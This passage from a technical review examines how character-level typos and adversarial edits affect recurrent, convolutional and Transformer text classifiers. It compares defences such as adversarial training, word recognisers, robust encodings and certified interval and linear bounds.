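| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| Stars of Yelp reviews | 5 | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Language of tweets, as characters | 43 | 52.1% | 85.6% |
| Language of tweets, as bytes | 43 | 28.1% | 85.0% |

The last two rows use the same tweets. Many alphabets need two or more bytes per character, so the average tweet is 69 characters long but 118 bytes long. The GRU's accuracy nearly halves with the longer byte input, while the convolutional result hardly changes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the cause could be either the extra length or the need to group bytes into characters. In a recurrent network, information from the first character must pass through every later step, while stacked convolutional layers can connect distant characters in far fewer steps.

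So recurrence does seem to be a handicap when a classifier reads long texts one character at a time. Such a classifier is less confident in its correct labels, but it isn't necessarily more fragile. If it makes little use of distant characters, typos in them may also have little effect. BERT's result under attack is another reason not to judge robustness by clean accuracy.

Gao and colleagues attacked both convolutional networks and LSTMs, but gave them different input formats. We therefore can't tell from either study whether a convolutional network would withstand an attack better than an LSTM that receives the same characters.

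### Random typos in large language models

Large language models can classify a text from a written instruction and a few examples. The following studies show whether these much larger models, with far more training, still have trouble with misspellings. The models tested are all Transformers, so the studies can't compare them with recurrent networks.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 18 models in 12 languages. It adds typos with a program that imitates mistakes on the keyboard used for each language. The program puts typos in longer words more often, swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, and doesn't change numbers. English readers found about 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with 5 of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard.

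The task closest to ordinary text classification was language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score hardly changed. With seven typos for every ten words, the OLMo models, which learned mainly from English, still lost less than 10 points. On school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' score fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate. Part of the difference between the tasks may come from the scoring, since guessing one of three labels is right about a third of the time, but guessing a number is almost never right.

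Larger models lost less to typos. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score, while the largest still lost 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues found that typos generally did less harm in languages with plenty of training text. Keyboard-like typos also did less harm than less realistic ones, possibly because the models' training text contained many real typos. A recurrent classifier trained only on edited news articles would not have this advantage.

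### Does splitting a word into pieces do the damage?

BERT receives a misspelled word as several unfamiliar pieces. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested splitting without misspelling. They gave large language models correctly spelled mathematics problems in which every character was a separate input unit.

The larger models lost little accuracy when their input was split into single characters. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, solved 95.6% of the mathematics problems with normal input and 93.0% with split input. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Even the large version of BERT has only 0.34 billion parameters, so splitting alone may be a serious problem for a model of its size, although mathematics is a much harder task than judging a film review.

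Zhuo and colleagues also inserted one or more invisible characters after every visible one. This is much heavier than ordinary typos, and the characters were random, not chosen to cause errors. The table gives the share of problems solved, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
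| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These models are all Transformers and score within three points of one another on unaltered text, but their scores range from 10% to 88.5% when one character is inserted for each visible character. Differences in size, training and the way they work through a problem can evidently matter a great deal within one architecture, so a gap between one LSTM and one Transformer is weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

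How the text is split can still matter in a large model. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. They found that the single "A"s often merged with neighbouring letters into misleading pieces. When they kept every character separate, the anomaly disappeared.

### Random and chosen changes inside a Transformer

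In every layer of a Transformer, later positions can draw directly on a changed word. The effect of an edit therefore doesn't have to be carried through hundreds of steps to reach distant text, as it does in a recurrent network.

*How Perturbations Propagate* tracks character-level changes through the layers of GPT-2, an early language model. Of the six kinds of change tested, random characters and keyboard typos left GPT-2's hidden states least similar to those for the clean text. But misspellings often change the number of word pieces the text is split into, so the comparison may match up different parts of the text, which may partly explain the low similarity.

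The study also measures how well GPT-2 predicts each next piece of text. On clean text, the correct piece typically gets a probability of about 2%. Replacing 5% of the characters lowers this to 0.2%, while replacing 5% of the word pieces lowers it only to 0.8%. But the character changes affect many more words. If each letter has a 5% chance of being replaced, about 23% of five-letter words will contain an error. The prediction score probably also counts the damaged pieces, which are hard to predict and which a classifier wouldn't have to predict.

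The researchers selected positions at random and used a version of HotFlip to find harmful replacements for the word pieces there. For comparison, they also put random pieces in the same positions. When they replaced up to 5% of the pieces, GPT-2's average loss rose by 1.46 with chosen replacements and by 0.89 with random ones. Chosen replacements also did more damage than random ones in three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models.

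The gap between chosen and random changes is therefore not unique to recurrent networks. It is smaller here than in most attacks on classifiers, probably because the search couldn't choose which positions to change. The changes also replaced whole pieces, so the result doesn't show how much effect a well-chosen typo would have.

### What a controlled test would look like

None of these comparisons changes only the architecture and then searches for the most damaging character edits to a classifier's input. *MambaByte*, described in the previous section, varies the input format while keeping the same newer recurrent design, and it uses random noise. *Byte Latent Transformer* compares byte and subword models, but not recurrent and non-recurrent ones.

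Researchers could test directly whether recurrence is the cause by training an LSTM, a convolutional network and a small Transformer from scratch on the same film reviews, with single bytes as input. This would take fairly little compute if the reviews were short. They could also include xLSTM and RWKV, two recurrent designs developed for language modelling. Testing several recurrent designs is important because the basic Elman network failed on one artificial language that LSTMs and GRUs handled well.

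A sentence of 100 characters has at most about 14,000 single edits with an alphabet of 70 symbols, so a computer could try them all on every network. This would prevent a network from looking robust only because the search method worked poorly on it. The researchers should attack only sentences that all the networks label correctly before any edits, and check whether the networks are similarly confident about them. Otherwise a weak classifier could appear fragile only because it was barely confident in its correct answers.

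If the recurrent networks still failed more often, recurrence would be a likely cause. If all the networks failed about equally often, the input format and the training data would be more likely causes than recurrence. Repeating the test with all the networks pre-trained equally on large amounts of text would then show whether this pre-training helps one architecture more than another.

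## What protects a recurrent classifier, and what can be proved?

Several defences reduce the damage that typos do. A classifier can be trained on misspelled texts, a second network can correct the words first, or a fixed table can merge words easily mistaken for one another. How well each defence works depends heavily on the test. Some hold up against random typos but fail against an attacker who tries many edits on the defended classifier.

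A proof covers every edit in a stated set, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But proofs are hard to get for recurrent networks that read long texts, and some cover changes that are quite different from typos.

### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training trains a network on both original texts and attacked versions of them. For each batch, a program searches for edits that raise the current network's loss, then adds the edited texts with their original labels. It searches again for the next batch because the network has changed and other edits may now raise the loss more.

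Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to alter the training texts for their character-based LSTM news classifier. To save time, they made only substitutions and chose them all from a single gradient. They changed 20% of the characters in each text, or about 48 in a 240-character item.

For comparison, they trained one network on edits from a black-box search that tries random changes, and another with harmful noise added to the character vectors. They then attacked all the networks using HotFlip with beam search. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the success rate counts only items the network had labelled correctly.

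| Training | Error on unedited items | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited items only | 8.27% | 98.16% | about 2% |
| With edits from the black-box search | 8.60% | 95.63% | about 4% |
| With noise on the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% | about 12% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% | about 28% |

Training on HotFlip edits gave the best protection and slightly lowered the error on unedited items. But accuracy on edited items was still 28%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

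The attacker could adapt to the defence here because beam search used the gradients of the network it was attacking. Beam search also searched more thoroughly than the program that produced the training edits. A single gradient scores each substitution as if it were the only one. Two letters in "beautiful" may both score highly because changing either one spoils the word, even if changing both does little more harm. Beam search recomputes the gradient after each edit, so it finds combinations that the network wasn't trained on.

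Using beam search in training as well would take a lot of computation. With a beam of 10 and 24 edits, it needs about 240 passes in each direction for each of the 120,000 training texts. The test covered only substitutions, so we don't know how well this network would handle insertions and deletions.

### Random typos in training

Random typos are much easier to produce, and training on them helps when the test typos are also random. In *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on film-review sentences along with ten randomly edited copies of each. When 20% of the characters in the test sentences were deleted, this training raised BERT's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75, while the score on unedited sentences stayed at 0.86. RoBERTa gained about as much on a language-inference task, but lost four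 points on unedited text.

The same program produced the typos for training and testing, and nobody searched for typos that would cause errors. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained BERT with four randomly edited copies of each text, then ran such a search. The attacker could edit each word once. Under this attack, accuracy averaged 12.2% over six tasks, compared with 6.6% without the extra training.

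Pruthi and colleagues found a similar result with a single edit per sentence. BERT's accuracy under attack was 45.8% with ordinary training, 41.0% after training on random edits and 47.0% after adversarial training. The networks fitted their training data well but couldn't handle attacks on words new to them. They had apparently learned particular misspellings rather than how to ignore typos in general. Pruthi and colleagues didn't repeat this test with their LSTMs.

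*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on word substitutions, reviews earlier defences and also concludes that the protection from retraining depends on how varied the attacked texts in the training data are. The retrained classifier remains vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

### Correcting the words first

If a recogniser corrects "beuatiful" to "beautiful", the classifier never receives the typo. Pruthi and colleagues used a semi-character network for this, a design that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2017. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, regardless of order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" both start with "b", end with "l" and have the same letters in between, so the network receives the same input for both.

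With 66 possible characters, this description takes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers per word. A small bidirectional LSTM takes the descriptions of all the words in a sentence and predicts the correct word at each position from a vocabulary of 10,000. It is trained on film reviews that a program has randomly misspelled. Only context can distinguish pairs like "form" and "from", which have the same description.

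The recogniser's vocabulary doesn't include every word, so it sometimes outputs the unknown token. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for these cases:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the writer spelled it.
- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second recogniser, trained on a larger set of reviews, which chooses from about 78,000 words.

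The table shows how often each version got a word wrong when typos were random, and how accurate two LSTM classifiers were after one well-chosen edit of any type. After the Deadline is a free spelling checker that takes context into account.

| Correction | Word errors | Word-level LSTM | Character-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 32.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 55.8% | 46.5% |
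| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 63.2% | 51.6% |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9% | 59.6% | 53.6% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 10.6% | 63.2% | 55.2% |

The character-level LSTM gained 23 points from the neutral fallback, while the word-level LSTM gained only 5. The word-level LSTM did slightly worse with the spelling checker than with no correction.

Swaps lost almost all their effect, as we would expect if the recogniser ignores the order of inner letters. With the neutral fallback, the word-level LSTM scored 80.1% before the attack, 80.1% after one swap and 79.9% after two.

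The attacker could probably adapt to this defence. Pruthi and colleagues treat the recogniser and the classifier as one model and define robustness by the worst edit for that model. They don't say outright that the attacker tried each edit on both together, but their definition implies it.

### Why the most accurate recogniser protected less

The background fallback made the fewest word errors, but the neutral fallback protected both LSTMs better. One reason is that the error rate averages over random typos, while an attacker needs only one typo that the recogniser gets wrong in a harmful way.

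The larger vocabulary also gives the attacker more options. If the recogniser doesn't know a word, the neutral fallback turns all its misspellings into "a", while the background recogniser may turn them into several different words. This raises sensitivity, a measure of how many different inputs reach the classifier. For a word-level classifier, sensitivity was 13.1% with the background fallback and 11.3% with the neutral one.

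A wrong guess can also do more harm than a neutral word. Suppose an attacker misspells "touching" as "toching" and the recogniser reads it as "torching". The classifier then loses a positive word and may gain a negative one. If the recogniser had output "a" instead, the classifier would only have lost the positive word.

For the character-level LSTM, the background fallback did at least beat pass-through, which lets unrecognised misspellings reach the classifier unchanged.

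The neutral fallback can lower accuracy on correct text, because it also removes correctly spelled words that the recogniser doesn't know. On the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited pairs from 89% to 84%, partly by replacing names. Two well-chosen edits then lowered accuracy only to 82.5%.

A better recogniser might make fewer mistakes without a larger vocabulary. *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict the correct word from the sentence and also to rebuild it letter by letter, so the network learns which letters usually follow one another. When a program substituted an inner letter in every word of more than three letters, this network recognised 90.5% of the words, compared with 87.1% for the semi-character network. With a letter missing, the figures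 were 95.9% and 91.6%.

The network did much worse on kinds of typo it hadn't been trained on. After training only on scrambled inner letters, it recognised 71.4% of the words with a substituted letter. Training on all four kinds of typo together raised this to 91.5%. Wang and colleagues tested only word recognition, without a classifier or an attacker. Given the results of Pruthi and colleagues, better recognition doesn't guarantee better protection.

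### Character vectors trained on typos

A classifier can also learn to cope with typos itself if it builds its word vectors from letters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, tested this on bidirectional LSTMs. In every pass through the training data, a program made one random edit in each word. Training then minimised

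$$L = L_{\text{true}} + \alpha L_{\text{noisy}} + \beta L_{\text{diff}},$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is the loss on the correct text and $L_{\text{noisy}}$ is the loss on the misspelled text. $L_{\text{diff}}$ is the mean squared difference between the vectors of each correct word and its misspelling. It is meant to prevent cases like "loral", whose vector was closer to "moral" than to "local" in HotFlip's classifier.

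Liu and colleagues ranked words by their gradients and misspelled them in that order, up to a total edit distance of 30. They also replaced words with misspellings that people had actually made. The table gives accuracy on AG's News in per cent for a word-level LSTM and for versions with character vectors from convolutional filters:

| Network | Unedited | Chosen words misspelled | Natural misspellings |
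|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 92.2 | 53.4 | 82.5 |
| Character vectors | 92.0 | 71.0 | 87.9 |
| Character vectors and $L_{\text{diff}}$ | 91.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| Character vectors and $L_{\text{noisy}}$ | 91.9 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Character vectors and both | 92.2 | 84.3 | 89.5 |

Training on misspelled text ($L_{\text{noisy}}$) made the biggest difference after the switch to character vectors. Adding $L_{\text{diff}}$ to it changed almost nothing.

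This attack was fairly mild. It chose words carefully but made a random edit in each, without checking whether another edit would do more damage. It therefore hardly exploited the main weakness of character-level networks, which is that an attacker can try many misspellings. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they ranked the words again for each defended network. DeepWordBug's best method had left a similar word-level LSTM with 21.3%, compared with 53.4% here.

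Under gradient-based attack, the best model kept an average of 93.19% of its original accuracy across five datasets. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this figure as the share of adversarial examples that the models "can defend". A word-level LSTM with the spell checker After the Deadline kept 91.1%. The best model's accuracy under attack ranged from 0.5 points below that of this simple combination to 1.6 points above it. Its advantage was clearer on natural misspellings, where it was 4 to 9 points more accurate. Many of these misspellings differ from the correct word by more letters than the spell checker can handle.

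After the Deadline did well here but poorly in the test by Pruthi and colleagues, probably because their attacker tried every allowed edit. The ranking of the two vocabulary sizes also reversed. With 30 edits on AG's News, a semi-character recogniser with 78,000 words kept accuracy at 79.9%, while one with 10,000 words kept it at 68.8%. A low error rate seems to matter more than limiting the attacker's options when nobody searches for the recogniser's mistakes.

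### Merging words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues further limited the attacker's options with robust encodings, a method that replaces each word with a code before the classifier receives it. It assigns the codes so that most typos don't change them.

Two words share a typo if one edit to each can produce the same string. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If both words have the same code, it doesn't matter which of them the writer meant by "aut". In the tests with BERT, the code for a group of words was its most frequent word.

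The simplest version puts all words linked by shared typos into one group. This can make the groups too large. "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code and the classifier can't tell them apart.

A second version merges groups only where this is worth the loss of detail. It starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair that most increases

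$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}.$$

Stability (Stab) is higher when the typos of common words lead to fewer different codes, and fidelity (Fid) is higher when common words have their own codes. Setting $\gamma = 0$ counts only stability and gives the first version. Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.3$ because it worked best on film reviews. If a typo could come from words in two groups, it gets the code of the more frequent word.

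The attacker could make one edit in each word but could not change its first or last letter. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and an average film-review sentence has about $10^{97}$. That is too many to search, but the versions produce very few different codes. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every version produced the same codes. Most of the others had fewer than nine combinations of codes, so the researchers could find the classifier's exact worst-case accuracy by running it on every combination.

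The table gives averages over six tasks. The beam search tried only a small sample of the possible edits.

| System | Unedited | Beam search | All allowed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | too many to test |
| BERT, trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | too many to test |
| BERT with a semi-character recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | too many to test |
| BERT with codes, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
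| BERT with codes, selective merging | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The codes lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text by 10 points, but the worst allowed edits lowered it by only 5 more. The recogniser's true worst-case accuracy is probably well below 35.3%.

The last column covers every edit in the set, so whether the attacker can adapt no longer matters here. An attacker could still go outside the set by changing a first or last letter, adding a space or making two edits in one word.

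Jones and colleagues didn't test a recurrent network, but their method doesn't depend on the classifier. If two words in a sentence each have two possible codes, an LSTM would have to classify four versions, and getting all four right would prove it robust on that sentence. The codes usually keep some of the word's meaning, unlike the unknown token in a word-level LSTM.

### Interval bound propagation step by step

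Without such codes, there are usually too many edited texts to test one by one. Interval bound propagation instead calculates, for each number in the network, a range that includes every value the number could take across those texts.

The four-word network from earlier uses $h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and labels a text "positive" if the last state is above 0. "Beautiful" has an input of 1 and the unknown token an input of 0, so we let the second input be anything from 0 to 1. Since tanh is increasing, we get the lowest state by using the lowest input and previous state, and the highest state by using the highest values of both.

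| Step | Word | Input | Range of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | beautiful, or a typo | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.762 |
| 3 | film | 0 | 0 to 0.595 |
| 4 | drags | −0.5 | −0.462 to 0.036 |

The last range includes 0, so the method can't certify the label. In this case, a typo does change it. If the text ended with "charms" instead, with an input of 0.2, the last state would lie between 0.197 and 0.626. All these values are positive, which proves that no typo in "beautiful" can change the label.

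A range that includes 0 doesn't prove that a damaging edit exists, because the range may contain values that no real text produces. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit.

### From single edits to several

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to film-review sentences and AG's News, but with shallow convolutional networks rather than recurrent ones.

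With a separate range for every character, the calculation would allow all the characters to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead start with the original input $x_0$ and the inputs $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ that differ from it by one substitution. For a budget of $\delta$ substitutions, they stretch each change by a factor of $\delta$:

$$z^{(m)} = x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0)$$

These points and the original are the corners of a shape that contains every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions. Suppose a text has inputs (1, 1) and each substitution turns one of them into 0. For $\delta = 2$, the corners are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The text with both substitutions, (0, 0), lies halfway between the last two. The shape also contains points such as (−1, 1) that don't match any text, so the bounds may be looser than necessary.

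The calculation passes each corner through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every unit. Later layers turn these ranges into new ranges, as in the four-word example. The calculation then compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for each other label. If the correct label's lowest score is higher than all of these, no text in the set can change the prediction.

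The bounds are cheap enough to use during training. Huang and colleagues minimise

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $z$ contains the ordinary scores for the labels, and $\hat z$ combines the worst possible score for the correct label $y$ with the best possible scores for the others. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then increasingly learns to have a provable margin.

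Training used up to three character substitutions, and testing used one to six. Jones and colleagues quote a robust accuracy of 74.9% for three substitutions on film-review sentences. With their own encodings, BERT reached 80.7% on the same task with a typo in every word, including insertions and deletions. Part of that advantage comes from BERT, which is a much stronger classifier than a shallow convolutional network.

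The set of substitutions also seems to have been small. Huang and colleagues mention that the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three keyboard typos. The sentence has 26 letters, and there are exactly 2,951 ways to choose one, two or three of them (26 + 325 + 2,600), so each letter apparently had only one possible replacement. With five neighbouring keys per letter, there would be about 333,000 versions.

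### Why the bounds loosen over many steps

The ranges in the four-word example are exact because the state is a single number that rises when any input rises. When the state has several numbers, giving each its own range ignores how they depend on one another. Suppose two of them always equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next step subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1.

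A recurrent network can repeat this error at every step. Take an invented network with two numbers in its state, no tanh and no further inputs:

$$h_{t+1} = 0.6\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} h_t$$

This matrix rotates the state and shrinks it by 15%, so less than 4% of a disturbance is left after 20 steps. But the ranges grow. Each new number is 0.6 times the sum or difference of the two old ones, so if both ranges have width $w$, the new ones have width $0.6 \times 2w = 1.2w$. After 20 steps, the ranges are 38 times as wide as at the start. With tanh, they could grow only to the full span from −1 to 1, but at that width they would be useless.

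Jones and colleagues describe the same problem for deep networks and call the bounds vacuous for BERT. Shen and colleagues say that certified training performs catastrophically on large pre-trained models. A recurrent network applies its update once per word or character, so a word-level network reading a 175-word review is in this respect as deep as a network with 175 layers. Training with the bounds could favour weights that keep the ranges narrow, but long texts would still be harder to certify than short ones.

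### Bounds for LSTMs and GRUs

Straight lines can give tighter bounds than fixed ranges. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) use them in *POPQORN* for basic recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They describe their method as the first to give robustness guarantees for recurrent networks.

For inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, for example, $\tanh(x)$ lies above the line $0.762x$ and below the line $x$. Both lines are functions of $x$, so when a later step subtracts two numbers that depend on the same input, much of the shared part cancels. POPQORN starts at the output and works back to the first input, replacing each curve with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it. LSTMs also multiply gates by other values that depend on the input, so POPQORN has to bound these products with linear functions too.

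The result is a linear upper limit, $a \cdot x + c$, on each output. If the input vector may move by up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction from its original position $x_0$, the output can't exceed

$$a \cdot x_0 + \varepsilon \lVert a \rVert + c,$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$ when $\varepsilon$ is an ordinary distance. A lower limit follows in the same way. The certificate for a text is a radius $\varepsilon$ within which the correct label stays ahead.

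POPQORN applies to recurrent networks, but it certifies robustness to small shifts of the input vectors, not to typos. In a word-level LSTM, a typo in "beautiful" moves the input all the way from that word's vector to the vector for the unknown token. A radius large enough to include that jump would also include many points that no typo can reach, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. Ko and colleagues note that their method can limit the shift to part of the input, such as a single word, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

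When the input to a word-level LSTM has only a few typos, it is easier to test every case. If each typo turns a word into the unknown token, a 175-word review has 175 versions with one typo and 15,225 with exactly two, few enough to classify one by one. With exactly five typos there are about 1.3 billion, too many to test in practice. Typos that produce another dictionary word add some more versions.

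### When an edit changes the length

Insertions and deletions are harder to cover than substitutions. A substitution leaves every other character in its place, but an insertion near the start shifts all the characters after it. Almost every later position then contains a different character, so a method that sets a range for each position would have to allow nearly the whole text to change.

Since an insertion adds a step and a deletion removes one, a recurrent network may have reached the 49th, 50th or 51st character of the original text after 50 steps, even with at most one edit. One solution is to keep a separate set of ranges for each combination of original characters processed and edits made. The set for 50 characters and one edit has to cover both the texts in which the edit came earlier and those in which it comes at this point, and combining cases in this way loosens the bounds further.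 The sets form a table like the one used to compute edit distance, and a text of 600 characters with up to three edits needs $601 \times 4 = 2{,}404$ of them.

Robust encodings avoid this problem because their edits stay within words, so the number of codes never changes. The three methods cover quite different cases:

| Method | Networks | Changes covered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Huang and colleagues) | Shallow convolutional | A few character or synonym substitutions | 74.9% on film-review sentences with up to three character substitutions |
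| Linear bounds (Ko and colleagues) | Basic recurrent, LSTM, GRU | Small shifts of the input vectors | A certified radius for each text |
| Robust encodings (Jones and colleagues) | Any, but tested only with BERT | One inner edit in every word, including insertions and deletions | 80.7% on film-review sentences, 71.3% averaged over six tasks |
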